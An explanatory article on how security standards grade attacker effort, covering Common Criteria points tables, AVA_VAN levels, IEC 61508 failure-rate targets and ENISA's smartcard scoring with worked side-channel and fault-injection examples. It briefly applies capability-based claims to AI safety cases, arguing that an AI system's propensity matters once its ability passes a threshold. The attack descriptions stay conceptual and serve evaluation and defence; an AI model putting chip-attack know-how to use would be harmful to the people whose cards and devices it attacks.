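# Attack potential ratings and capability-based security levels

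## Why security standards grade the attacker's effort instead of the frequency of attacks

Attack potential is the effort that an attack on a product requires. Evaluators score it from the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment, and a product earns its certificate by resisting attacks up to a given grade of effort. A capability-based security level is similarly a grade of protection defined by the kind of attacker it should withstand, perhaps a curious amateur at the lowest level and a well-funded intelligence service at the highest.

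Three such standards are widely used. The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) set out how independent laboratories evaluate the security of IT products such as smartcards and operating systems. IEC 62443 covers industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, and grades their protection in four levels by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. ISO/SAE 21434 covers road vehicles. Engineers who follow it rate how easy each route of attack would be, then combine that rating with the damage the attack would do.

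None of these grades estimates how many attacks to expect in a year. This omission looks strange to a safety engineer, because safety engineering normally works with frequencies. The reasons for the omission explain what a security certificate can and cannot guarantee.

### The basic terms

The Common Criteria (2022) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could use to violate a product's security requirements in some environment, not necessarily the customer's. A threat agent is any entity that could act harmfully on something the owner values. A threat consists of a threat agent, the harmful act and the thing at stake, and an attacker is a threat agent who acts on purpose. The definition of a threat agent depends on what the agent could do, regardless of whether it wants to.

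Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets its security claims. The *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC), a European document from 1991, distinguished confidence that the developers built the security functions correctly from confidence that those functions are effective. Buyers could take the vendor's word for both or run their own tests, but ITSEC predicted that many would prefer an impartial assessment. Certification provides one. An evaluation laboratory examines the product (the "target of evaluation", or TOE), and a certification body confirms that the laboratory did its work properly.

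A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. In the study of AI systems, propensity means how likely a system is to attempt a harmful act, as distinct from its ability to carry one out. The same distinction applies to human attackers, though security engineers usually speak of their motivation or intent.

### How a frequency target works

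Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers equipment that must act correctly to keep people from harm, such as the guard that stops a press when a hand enters it. The general standard is IEC 61508. Its original vocabulary, in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Because this definition of risk includes probability, a designer can start from the risk that society will tolerate and work out how often the guard may fail. The result is a safety integrity level, or SIL.

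| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in frequent or continuous use | Probability of failure when called on, for a function in occasional use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Level 3 requires a guard in frequent use to average less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous running. Nobody can test a single guard for that long, so engineers add up the failure rates of the components in the chain, the method given in *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, a page of a Schneider Electric manual. In an invented example, the light curtain that detects the hand fails dangerously at 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the controller at 5 × 10⁻⁹ and the brake at 4 × 10⁻⁸. The sum is 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is under the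 limit of 10⁻⁷, so on this count the guard reaches level 3. A brake that failed at 9 × 10⁻⁸ would raise the total to 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ and lower the guard to level 2.

Experience can then confirm or refute the prediction. Ten thousand of the better guards, running continuously for a year, should produce between six and seven dangerous failures. If thirty occur, some of the component data are wrong.

The scale stops at one dangerous failure in a billion hours. According to the draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), this limit reflects what engineers can currently achieve with relatively complex systems.

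### Random, systematic and adversarial failure

Adding up rates only makes sense if the rates exist and are stable. Hardware that wears out roughly meets this condition. No one can predict when a particular relay will stick, but relays of one type stick at a fairly steady rate. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in an oil-drilling glossary, explains that this steadiness makes probability calculations possible. The entry also counts human errors as random when they are slips in routine work or come from tiredness or lack of attention. People can therefore have a failure rate for unintentional errors.

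IEC 61508 draws the line more narrowly, defining a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware. Every other failure is systematic, meaning that it follows deterministically from a cause and goes away only when someone changes the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. In a mailing-list post titled *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018), the safety engineer Peter Ladkin warned that statisticians don't use "random" this way and explained the standard's usage as "It means that your kit breaks." Morgan (2018), replying under the same title, found the definition of random failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that flip a bit in memory. The boundary is imprecise, but the distinction is real, because hardware wears out one unit at a time while a design fault is present in every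 copy from the day it ships.

Design faults are hard to express as a frequency even when nobody is attacking. IEC's 2025 draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", and it lets a manufacturer that has met all the standard's requirements treat the numerical target as achieved. For software, the figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour is therefore partly a convention that represents an amount of careful work, which engineers hope corresponds to a low failure rate. *Systematic Failures and Proability* [sic] (Schäbe, 2025) likewise names hazard analysis and specifying measures to reduce risk as a main instrument against such failures. This helps designers remove faults but doesn't measure how many remain.

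Still, an accidental design fault has some connection to frequency, because ordinary use has to trigger it. Suppose a controller crashes on one particular sequence of eight bytes. If its traffic were random, that sequence would appear about once in 2⁶⁴ messages, and at a million messages a second the average wait would be more than half a million years. A safety engineer could reasonably ignore the fault. But an attacker who has read the code can deliberately send those eight bytes, which raises the probability of a crash from negligible to one, even though the fault and the hardware are the same.

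Reuse makes attack frequency even harder to predict. A specialist may have needed six months to find the eight bytes, but sending them to the next controller takes seconds, and every copy of the product will crash in the same way. Such a product could have no recorded attacks for ten years and thousands in the following week. The ten years without attacks would show only that nobody had found the fault yet, or that nobody had used it. They would not be evidence of a low rate, since nothing was being sampled.

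Redundancy also protects less well against attacks than against accidents. Two independent channels that each fail once in a thousand demands should fail together once in a million. If both run the same software, one malicious input defeats both, so the probability of a joint failure is much higher than one in a million. Building the second channel differently helps a good deal against accidents but less against an attacker, who can study each channel in turn and strike when both attacks are ready.

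Attackers also adapt to what they learn, whereas publishing a bearing's failure rate does not make the bearing wear faster. Attackers read a product's certificate and patch notes, and when a defender closes the easiest route, they look for the next easiest.

Attack frequencies do exist for some crimes, such as card fraud, which banks count and insurers price. But those statistics cover many similar attacks by methods already in use, so they are a poor guide for a new product whose first serious flaw is still undiscovered.

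The safety standard leaves most of the problem to other standards. Under its definition, a controller that crashes because someone hacked it has failed "systematically", and systematic failures have no measurable rate. IEC's draft requires designers to consider malevolent and unauthorised acts when they analyse hazards, but it sets no requirements for dealing with them beyond that stage and refers the reader to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 series. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the scope given in IEC (2026) divides the work in the same way.

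### The conditional claim

Security evaluators replace the frequency target with the claim that a product resists attackers up to grade X. The claim means that an attack fails if the attacker has attack potential of at most X and the owner runs the product in the environment the evaluation assumed.

The Common Criteria applies this principle literally in its definitions. An exploitable vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use against the product in its intended environment. A residual vulnerability is one that only an attacker with greater attack potential than anticipated could use there. A product's certificate can therefore be correct even if the product contains several residual vulnerabilities that the laboratory knows about and has described in its files.

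A residual vulnerability can therefore become exploitable without any change to the product, for example when a new tool lets a mediocre attacker do what only a strong one could do before.

A simple decomposition of risk shows how much the claim leaves open:

risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × severity

The certificate covers only the middle term, and only for attackers at or below X. It doesn't show whether any attacker of grade X exists or will attempt an attack. Suppose two companies buy the same certified door controller. One uses it to guard a warehouse of garden furniture, and the other uses it to guard a vault that three capable criminal groups have been watching for a year. The certified claim is the same and equally true for both companies, but few people would call their risks equal. The certificate also doesn't show how the product performs against attackers above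 X, where it might hold out a little longer or fail at once.

The separation between effort and frequency isn't quite complete. A note to the Common Criteria definition of attack potential lists motivation, along with expertise and resources, among the attacker's relevant properties. Motivation affects both how much effort an attacker will spend and whether they attack at all.

An evaluation result also depends on the assumed environment and scope. The *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* give the example of a product with known covert channels, hidden paths through which information can leak. If the system around it has no requirement to keep data confidential, the channels are irrelevant and the product passes. The Common Criteria also leave the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms outside their scope, so a national scheme must arrange separately for any check of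 the mathematics. They also warn that unsuitable methods or irrelevant properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results", even when the laboratory follows every rule.

Likelihood still affects the choice of grade, because that choice involves guessing who might attack, but the laboratory never has to make this guess. Under the Common Criteria, the "risk owner", normally the customer, defines the security needs and is supposed to derive them from risk analysis and policy. Whether this is enough for a sound decision about risk is disputed.

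The same form of claim is appealing when the possible attacker is an AI system. If developers can show that the system's ability is below X, they do not need to know its propensity to attack, which is much harder to test, because any attempt would fail. Once the system's ability passes X, this argument no longer holds, and developers can only argue from the system's propensity.

### From three words in 1991 to the present standards

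Grading by the attacker is older than any of the three current standards. For years the baseline for security evaluation was the American *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. *Common criteria for IT security evaluation*, a history of the field, dates it to 1985. Britain, Germany and France then wrote their own criteria. Manufacturers did not want a different test in each country, so the three countries and the Netherlands merged their work into ITSEC, whose version 1.2 appeared in June 1991.

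The *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* separated how rigorously developers had built and documented a product, graded from E1 to E6, from the strength of its critical mechanisms, meaning those whose failure would create a security weakness. Evaluators rated the minimum strength of these mechanisms as basic, medium or high. "Basic" meant protection against random, accidental subversion, though a knowledgeable attacker might get through. "Medium" meant protection against attackers with limited opportunities or resources. "High" meant that only attackers with a high level of expertise, opportunity and resources could succeed, and that success was beyond normal practicality. If evaluators found an exploitable vulnerability and the developer did not remove it before the evaluation ended, the product failed with a rating of E0, regardless of the quality of its documentation.

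ITSEC's lowest grade, "basic", is still close to safety engineering, which deals with accidental failures. Deliberate attackers first appear at "medium", and from there upwards the scale measures only what they have to work with. ITSEC's short definitions put no figure on "limited" resources or a "high" level of expertise, which left a great deal to the evaluator's judgment.

ITSEC did not last long as a separate scheme. Security authorities from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands worked with the international standards bodies to combine it with the North American criteria. According to the leaflet *Common Criteria Certification*, the result was the Common Criteria, whose version 2.1 became ISO 15408. The current edition dates from November 2022. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), a guide to that revision,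 distinguishes two approaches to evaluation. In the specification-based approach, the laboratory carries out activities that experts have fixed in advance for a type of product. In the attack-based approach, evaluators look for ways to break the product and score the effort each one takes, using a table of points that developed from the three words of 1991.

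## How the Common Criteria score an attack

The points table is in an annex to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's (CCMB's) *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual that evaluation laboratories work from. The manual is known in the field as CEM:2022. ISO also published it as ISO/IEC 18045:2022, and the two versions do not differ in content or technical wording, according to CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025).

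When evaluators find a way to break a product, they award points for five kinds of effort the attack required, then look up the total in a table that gives the grade of attacker who could have done it. Adding the points is quick, but deciding whether the attack needed an expert or only a competent technician takes longer and can change the verdict.

### How hard the laboratory looks

A laboratory can only score the attacks it has found, so the result depends first on the search. The Common Criteria set requirements for this search in a family called AVA_VAN (vulnerability assessment, vulnerability analysis), which has five levels. The developer claims a level in the security target, the document that sets out what the product protects and under what conditions. The level determines how strong an attacker the product must resist and how thoroughly the evaluators must search.

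At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses. AVA_VAN.2 adds an unstructured analysis based on experience and a checklist of generic attacks: bypassing a security check, tampering with it, guessing a secret directly, monitoring what leaks out, and exploiting misuse that results from bad instructions. At AVA_VAN.3, they also follow up anything suspicious in the design documents, such as a needlessly complicated interface. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, they must plan the analysis in advance and cover all the design evidence. ICCC's *AVA_VAN in Practice* (2026), a workshop at the annual Common Criteria conference, warned developers that from AVA_VAN.3 upwards evaluators work from the product's architecture and its implementation, which for software means the source code. At every level, the evaluators then try the attacks, acting as an attacker of the relevant grade.

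The lowest score in a laboratory's report therefore measures the difficulty of the easiest attack that the laboratory found. Somebody else may later find an easier one, so the score is an upper bound on the product's resistance. A more thorough search makes the bound tighter.

### The five factors

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker needs to discover that a weakness may exist, develop a method and carry out the attack. Evaluators assume the worst case when they estimate it. Expertise means general knowledge, for example of internet protocols or common attacks on this type of product. Knowledge of the TOE means information about this particular product, which evaluators rate by how closely the developer guards it.

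The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies they need. Long access raises the risk of detection, and attacks on hardware often destroy the copy. Equipment covers hardware and software, including attack scripts.

| Factor | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day | 0 |
| | Up to one week | 1 |
| | Up to two weeks | 2 |
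| | Up to one month | 4 |
| | Up to two months | 7 |
| | Up to three months | 10 |
| | Up to four months | 13 |
| | Up to five months | 15 |
| | Up to six months | 17 |
| | More than six months | 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: no particular expertise | 0 |
| | Proficient: familiar with how this type of product behaves | 3 |
| | Expert: knows the underlying algorithms, hardware and attack techniques | 6 |
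| | Multiple experts: distinct steps need experts from different fields | 8 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public: available on the internet, for example | 0 |
| | Restricted: shared with partners under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| | Sensitive: confined to particular teams at the developer | 7 |
| | Critical: known to a few individuals | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access | 0 |
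| | Easy: under a day of access and fewer than ten samples | 1 |
| | Moderate: under a month and fewer than a hundred samples | 4 |
| | Difficult: at least a month, or at least a hundred samples | 10 |
| | None: the attacker cannot get enough access | Attack not exploitable |
| Equipment | Standard: easy to obtain, or part of the product | 0 |
| | Specialised: obtainable without undue effort | 4 |
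| | Bespoke: custom-made, controlled or very expensive | 7 |
| | Multiple bespoke: distinct steps need different bespoke equipment | 9 |

If an attack requires several kinds of expertise, the highest level normally sets the score. Five proficient people still count as proficient, and "multiple experts" applies only when the fields are strictly different, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Evaluators may also choose a value between two rows. For instance, an attack that uses up twenty samples falls just outside "easy", so they can give it 2 or 3 points instead of 4.

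The level "none" excludes an attack from consideration. CCMB gives the example of a key that changes every week when the attack on it takes two weeks. The same applies to an attack that needs two undisturbed weeks in a building where guards make regular rounds. The exclusion would not apply to a product that attackers can reach over a network.

The points are added together, so very different attacks can get the same score. An expert working for a month with public information scores 10, as does a layman who needs three months. A proficient person with restricted documents and specialised equipment also scores 10 if the attack takes a day. CCMB acknowledges that the factors can substitute for one another, since better equipment may save time, and that the values are "not mathematically proven". It lets evaluation authorities adjust the values for a type of technology, which is how smartcards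 got their own table.

The scoring table has no row for motivation, even though motivation is part of the definition of attack potential. CCMB finds it hard to derive a probability of attack from motivation except at the two extremes. Motivation therefore influences the level a developer chooses but doesn't affect the points a laboratory awards.

### From points to a verdict

Evaluators need not score every weakness they suspect. They must score every attack that works, and they read the total off this scale:

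| Total points | Attack potential needed | Highest AVA_VAN level the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

This table is easy to misread by one row. AVA_VAN.5 means resistance to attackers with High potential, so a product fails at that level if an attack rated "High" succeeds. In CCMB's example, the developer claims AVA_VAN.5 and an attack worth 21 points succeeds. The product has resisted only Moderate attackers, so it fails the vulnerability assessment.

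Buyers more often see an evaluation assurance level, or EAL, which runs from 1 to 7. Each EAL is a package of requirements for design documents, testing, secure development and so on, which ISO/IEC (2026) assembles from individual assurance components. One of those components is an AVA_VAN level. In the 2022 edition of the criteria the packages line up with the attack scores as follows:

| AVA_VAN level | Attacker the product must resist | Lowest score a successful attack may have | Packages with this level |
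|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 10 | EAL1 |
| 2 | Basic | 10 | EAL2, EAL3 |
| 3 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 | EAL4 |
| 4 | Moderate | 20 | EAL5 |
| 5 | High | 25 | EAL6, EAL7 |

EAL2 and EAL3 therefore require resistance to the same attacker, and EAL3 only requires more evidence about other things. Developers can also replace one component of a package with a stronger one, which the Common Criteria call augmentation. Smartcard makers often combine EAL4 or EAL5 with AVA_VAN.5. A card certified at "EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5" has passed a stricter test of attack resistance than a product certified at EAL5 without augmentation, so buyers concerned about attackers should check the AVA_VAN number first.

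The cheapest successful attack decides the result. If the evaluators break the product in several ways, with total scores S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ, then

rating = min(S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ)

and one score below the threshold is enough to fail. Nine attacks at 30 points do not compensate for a tenth at 12. The true rating may be lower still, because CCMB warns that one vulnerability can make another easier to exploit, and a combination may deserve a lower score than any of its parts.

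Whoever writes a security target lists the attacks that must not succeed, scores each one and takes the highest total, because a product that withstands the highest-scoring attack should withstand the rest. If that total is in the Moderate range, the writer has to choose AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

### A remote software flaw

Suppose a laboratory finds a flaw in a network product that an attacker can exploit over the internet. An expert needs up to a month to find the flaw and build a working attack. The expert uses only public information and an ordinary computer, and nothing limits access to the product.

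| Factor | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one month | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **10** |

Ten points is the bottom of the Enhanced-Basic range. The product resists Basic attackers and meets AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, but it fails AVA_VAN.3 and all higher levels. It therefore cannot get an EAL4 certificate until the developer fixes the flaw.

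With three factors at zero, the result depends entirely on time and skill. If the expert had needed only two weeks, the total would have been 8 and the product would have failed at every level. The product would pass AVA_VAN.3 only if the same attack took one expert more than two months, AVA_VAN.4 only if it took more than four, and AVA_VAN.5 only if it took more than six. AI tools matter to this calculation because anything that shortens the expert's work can lower the level a product can pass.

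CCMB also includes a worked example of guessing a login code. Users choose a code of four to six digits, with no digit repeated and no runs such as 7654. In the worst case, everyone picks four digits, which leaves 5,026 possible codes (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040, minus 14 forbidden runs). The terminal locks after six wrong attempts but resets its counter after five minutes, so an attacker can make five attempts every five minutes without locking it. On average, the attacker finds the right code after 2,513 attempts, or about 42 hours.

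CCMB scores this attack at 1 point, based on a layman with standard equipment and no special knowledge, a matter of days and "easy" access. But its table gives 1 point for a few days and another for easy access, so the total should be 2. "Easy" access also means less than a day, so 42 hours at a terminal would count as "moderate" and bring the total to 5. CCMB then describes the result as too low to rate, although everything from 0 to 9 is Basic on its scale. The product fails at any of these scores. But if the manual's own example can come out at 1, 2 or 5, two laboratories could easily differ by a few points over a real attack, and the Enhanced-Basic range is only four points wide.

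### Who settles a disputed score

The evaluators might have found the remote flaw by reading the source code. The developer could then argue that a real attacker would also need the source code, which is sensitive information and adds 7 points. An expert with the code might finish in two weeks, for a total of 2 + 6 + 7 = 15, and the product would pass AVA_VAN.3. The laboratory might reply that an expert could reverse-engineer the published program without the source and finish in a month, for 10 points. If the laboratory is right, the lower score counts and the product fails.

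Evaluators often don't carry out an attack to the end, so much of the scoring is estimation. If an experiment reveals part of a secret key, they may work out how an attacker would get the rest and what resources that would take, as long as the complete attack is clearly realistic. They record the estimates and their reasons in a technical report, which goes to the evaluation authority.

The authority, in practice the certification body and usually a national agency, makes the final decision. The newest edition of the methodology (ISO/IEC, 2026) calls the authority's decision on the laboratory's overall result an "oversight verdict". Under the 2022 text, the authority can also settle some disputes in advance by giving guidance on the values or requiring a different method of calculation.

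This makes scores more consistent within one country than between countries. ISO/IEC (2026) lets each scheme decide how to handle questions of interpretation, subject to any agreements to recognise each other's certificates.

### The open top of the scale

The highest range includes every score from 25 points up. The highest values of the five factors add up to 57, but the effort behind such a score has no limit, because seven months of work and ten years of work both score 19 for elapsed time. There is no AVA_VAN.6, so no product can earn a certificate for resisting attackers beyond High, and a laboratory has no reason to work out whether the easiest attack it found scores 26 points or 50.

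A 25-point attack is also less demanding than the name "Beyond High" suggests. A single expert who spends seven months on public information, with unlimited access and standard equipment, reaches that score (19 + 6). So does a team of experts from different fields that finishes within six months (17 + 8). An intelligence service or a well-run criminal group could carry out either attack. A laboratory may find an attack of this kind and still pass the product at the highest level, so "High" does not mean that a product resists the strongest attackers in the world.

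### What happens to a score after certification

A score reflects how difficult an attack was when the laboratory calculated the score. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, argued that public knowledge advances faster than evaluations. The slides for this conference talk contrast a "CC world", in which laboratories have limited resources and varying expertise, with a "real world" of experts with unlimited resources, and put the real world two steps ahead. When someone publishes a new technique, laboratories learn it and improve, but certificates already issued do not change.

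The methodology assumes that whoever identifies an attack then has a step-by-step script for repeating it on another copy of the product. If the expert posts the script for the remote flaw online, a layman can run it in an afternoon with standard equipment. Every factor falls to zero, so the score drops from 10 to 0 and the product no longer resists any attacker.

Ruiz Gualda also explained how overestimating an attack's score leaves a real weakness in place. If an attack scores above the level the developer has claimed, the product passes as it is. If it scores at or below that level, the developer has to modify the product or tighten the conditions of use.

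The slides contain no data, and they exaggerate in describing attackers with unlimited resources, since many attackers are neither experts nor rich. The point about ageing doesn't depend on that description, however. Ruiz Gualda also distinguished restricted environments from products on open sale, a difference the general argument tends to omit. In a restricted environment, attackers struggle to get access and inside knowledge, so a laboratory that has both should outperform them. When anyone can buy the product and take it apart, the laboratory is competing with attackers anywhere in the world.

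One complaint in the slides was about a sentence in the methodology that excuses evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 from knowing specific conference papers or university theses. The sentence remains in the 2022 text, although evaluators at AVA_VAN.3 and above are expected to search that literature. A laboratory working at the lower levels could therefore follow the rules and still miss an attack that a researcher has described in full at a public conference.

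CCMB recognises that scores can fall. When a developer combines certified components into a larger product, the evaluators normally need not return to weaknesses that were already public during the earlier evaluations, but they must if it is apparent that an attack has become significantly easier, for instance because of new technology. This check happens only when somebody pays for a new evaluation. Some schemes have begun to monitor products between evaluations. The 2026 programme of ICCC, the Common Criteria conference, lists a talk by Cory Clark of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security on monitoring after certification.

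### The 2026 edition

ISO/IEC (2026) published the fourth edition of ISO/IEC 18045 in May, replacing the 2022 text. A new edition of the part of ISO/IEC 15408 that contains the assurance packages came out a month earlier.

In the foreword, ISO/IEC lists the main changes as alignment with the revised criteria, updated terminology and updated work units (the steps that evaluators carry out). The list doesn't mention the points table or the ranges, which suggests that the values have stayed the same, but a standards committee could change a few numbers in an annex without calling that a main change. Anyone scoring an attack under the new edition should therefore take the values from its Annex B.

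In 2022 that annex was informative, which in a standard means guidance, and CCMB described the points table as "intended as a guide". The annex is normative in 2026, so it is now part of the requirements. A laboratory may find it harder to depart from the annex on its own judgment, though how much harder depends on the wording of each clause.

The changeover will take time. In March 2026 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), the working group responsible for the criteria, was still revising the guide that relates the new edition to earlier ones. National schemes are also switching on their own schedules. In Japan, IPA stopped taking most applications under version 3.1, the version before the 2022 criteria, only in May 2024, and it allowed some exceptions until November 2025. Certificates under the older editions will remain in use for years, so a buyer comparing two products needs to check which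 edition each laboratory applied.

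## Finding an attack versus repeating it in smartcard evaluations

The general points table gives an attack a single score that covers everything from first suspecting a weakness to completing the break-in. That is too coarse for smartcards such as bank cards, SIM cards and electronic passports. An issuer may have millions of identical cards in circulation, so it wants to know both what it takes to break the first card and what it takes to break another once the method is on the internet.

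Smartcard evaluators therefore score the two separately, as identification (creating an attack and demonstrating it on the product) and exploitation (repeating it on another copy). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes the current rules in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) for EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made this version binding for certifications that start on or after 29 December 2025.

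### One attacker writes the script and another runs it

ENISA assumes that identification ends with a script, a step-by-step description of the attack that includes the equipment, the mathematics and details such as where and when to disturb the chip. A different attacker then follows the script on another card. Exploitation often takes less time and skill because this attacker does not have to search for the attack. It also rarely gets points for inside knowledge, because the script already contains what the first attacker had to learn.

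Full sharing of attack methods is a worst case. ENISA concedes in a footnote that criminals who attack for profit may not share their methods with rival gangs.

If every card of a type holds the same master key and the finder reads it out, the key itself goes into the script, and someone repeating the attack has nothing left to do. Evaluators then generally award no points for exploitation.

The final score is the sum of the scores for the two phases, on the reasoning that together they make up the complete attack. The total hides the difference between the effort of finding an attack and the effort of repeating it, which the split was meant to show. Suppose one attack needs experts from several fields, critical inside information and bespoke equipment for a month (21 points), after which a layman can repeat it in minutes with a card reader (2 points). Another attack scores 13 for identification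 and 10 for exploitation. Both total 23 and get the same grade, but once the scripts are public, repeating the first attack scores only 2 points, while repeating the second scores 10.

### The smartcard table

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
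| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (exceptional) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical information | 6 | 5 |
| | "Critical+" information, known to only a few people | 9 | Not practical |
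| Access to the TOE | Under 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 samples | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 samples | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 samples | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public or not required | 0 | Not applicable |
| | Restricted | 2 | Not applicable |
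| | Sensitive | 5 | Not applicable |
| | Critical | 9 | Not applicable |

Time adds fewer points here than in the general table, where six months of work can add 17. This is partly because ENISA expects the testing of a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months, so a laboratory seldom completes a long attack. Evaluators may use the four-month row only if their measurements let them calculate how the time would grow.

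The number of samples replaces the window of opportunity, because an attacker can buy a card and work on it at home for as long as they like.

The last factor covers special cards that a developer lends the laboratory, which have some protections switched off or use a key the evaluators already know. These cards save a lot of time, but a real attacker would have to steal one or persuade someone to supply one. Evaluators score the attack both with and without the special cards and normally keep the lower total.

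Several factors also have a "not practical" level, which rules an attack out much as "none" does in the general table. Where that level begins depends on the system that uses the card. An attack that takes a week is too slow if the bank deactivates a lost card's keys within days, but an attack on keys that the whole system shares could still be useful after a year.

Many borderline ratings fall between "proficient" and "expert". ENISA describes an expert as someone who can "innovate and adapt", for instance by inventing a technique or reworking a complex known one to get past a particular card's defences. A proficient attacker follows an existing procedure and adjusts the settings that the manual describes. Someone can also qualify as an expert by operating equipment that can't be learned from a manual alone. Laboratories have to rate the attack as an outsider would experience it, so an attack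 that would otherwise need an expert is still rated "expert" if the procedure for it exists only in the laboratory's own files.

Evaluators read the sum of both columns off this scale:

| Total points | Attackers the product resists | Highest AVA_VAN level it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
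| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The smartcard grades have the same names as those in the general methodology, but they refer to the attacker the product withstands rather than the attacker who would succeed. A score of 24 is therefore "Enhanced-Basic" on the smartcard scale and "High" on the general one.

### Extracting a key from a chip's power consumption

A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it is processing. In a side-channel attack, the attacker records these variations with an oscilloscope while the card uses its secret key, usually over many operations. For each possible value of a small part of the key, the attacker predicts how the power should have varied and compares the prediction with the recordings. The best match gives that part of the key, and the attacker moves on to the next. If only a few parts are missing at the end, a computer can try all the remaining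 combinations.

Suppose an expert finds such an attack in under a month, using documents that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. A proficient attacker then needs up to a week to repeat it on another card.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one month | 3 | Under one week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
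| Knowledge of the TOE | Restricted | 2 | Public | 0 |
| Access to the TOE | Under 10 samples | 0 | Under 10 samples | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| **Subtotal** | | **13** | | **10** |

The total is 23, so the card resists attackers only up to Enhanced-Basic and fails at the AVA_VAN.5 level that smartcard makers usually claim. *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), a catalogue of rated attacks on the chips in connected devices from the industry body GlobalPlatform, uses the same points and rates a very similar attack at 21. Its rating is two points lower because the attacker doesn't use restricted documents.

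To pass at AVA_VAN.5, the developer needs eight more points. Countermeasures that push both phases past a month add six (two for identification and four for exploitation). If repeating the attack also takes an expert, the last two points bring the total to the required 31. Six of the eight points come from exploitation, so under this table the developer gains most by making the attack harder to repeat on each card.

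If all the cards share the extracted key, exploitation scores no points, the total drops to 13 and the card gets no rating. The general table does not score exploitation separately, so it would give the attack 17 points whether or not the key is shared (4 for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 4 for equipment, with unlimited access). That is enough for AVA_VAN.3, even though the attack compromises every card if the key is shared and only one if it isn't.

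GlobalPlatform rates a similar pair of attacks, in which a brief electrical disturbance makes a chip accept unauthorised software. Identification scores 11 in both. The total is 13 if the attack reveals a secret common to all the devices, because a layman can then load the malicious software in under an hour, and 20 if somebody has to disturb each chip in turn.

Machine learning moves effort in the other direction, from exploitation to identification. ENISA describes attacks in which the finder trains a neural network on a card whose secrets are known, then recovers the target's key from a single recording. If this cut exploitation in the example to under an hour, the total would fall from 23 to 19. But the finder needs a suitable card to train on, and if such cards were available only under a non-disclosure agreement, that would add two points, bringing the total to 21.

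### How a technique loses points as it ages

A team may need months to invent an attack that later teams can learn from a published paper. ENISA therefore lets the certification body set a date after which the time and expertise needed to invent the technique no longer add points to the attack's rating. The scheme then harmonises this date across certification bodies. After that date, evaluators count only the work of applying the technique to the product they are evaluating.

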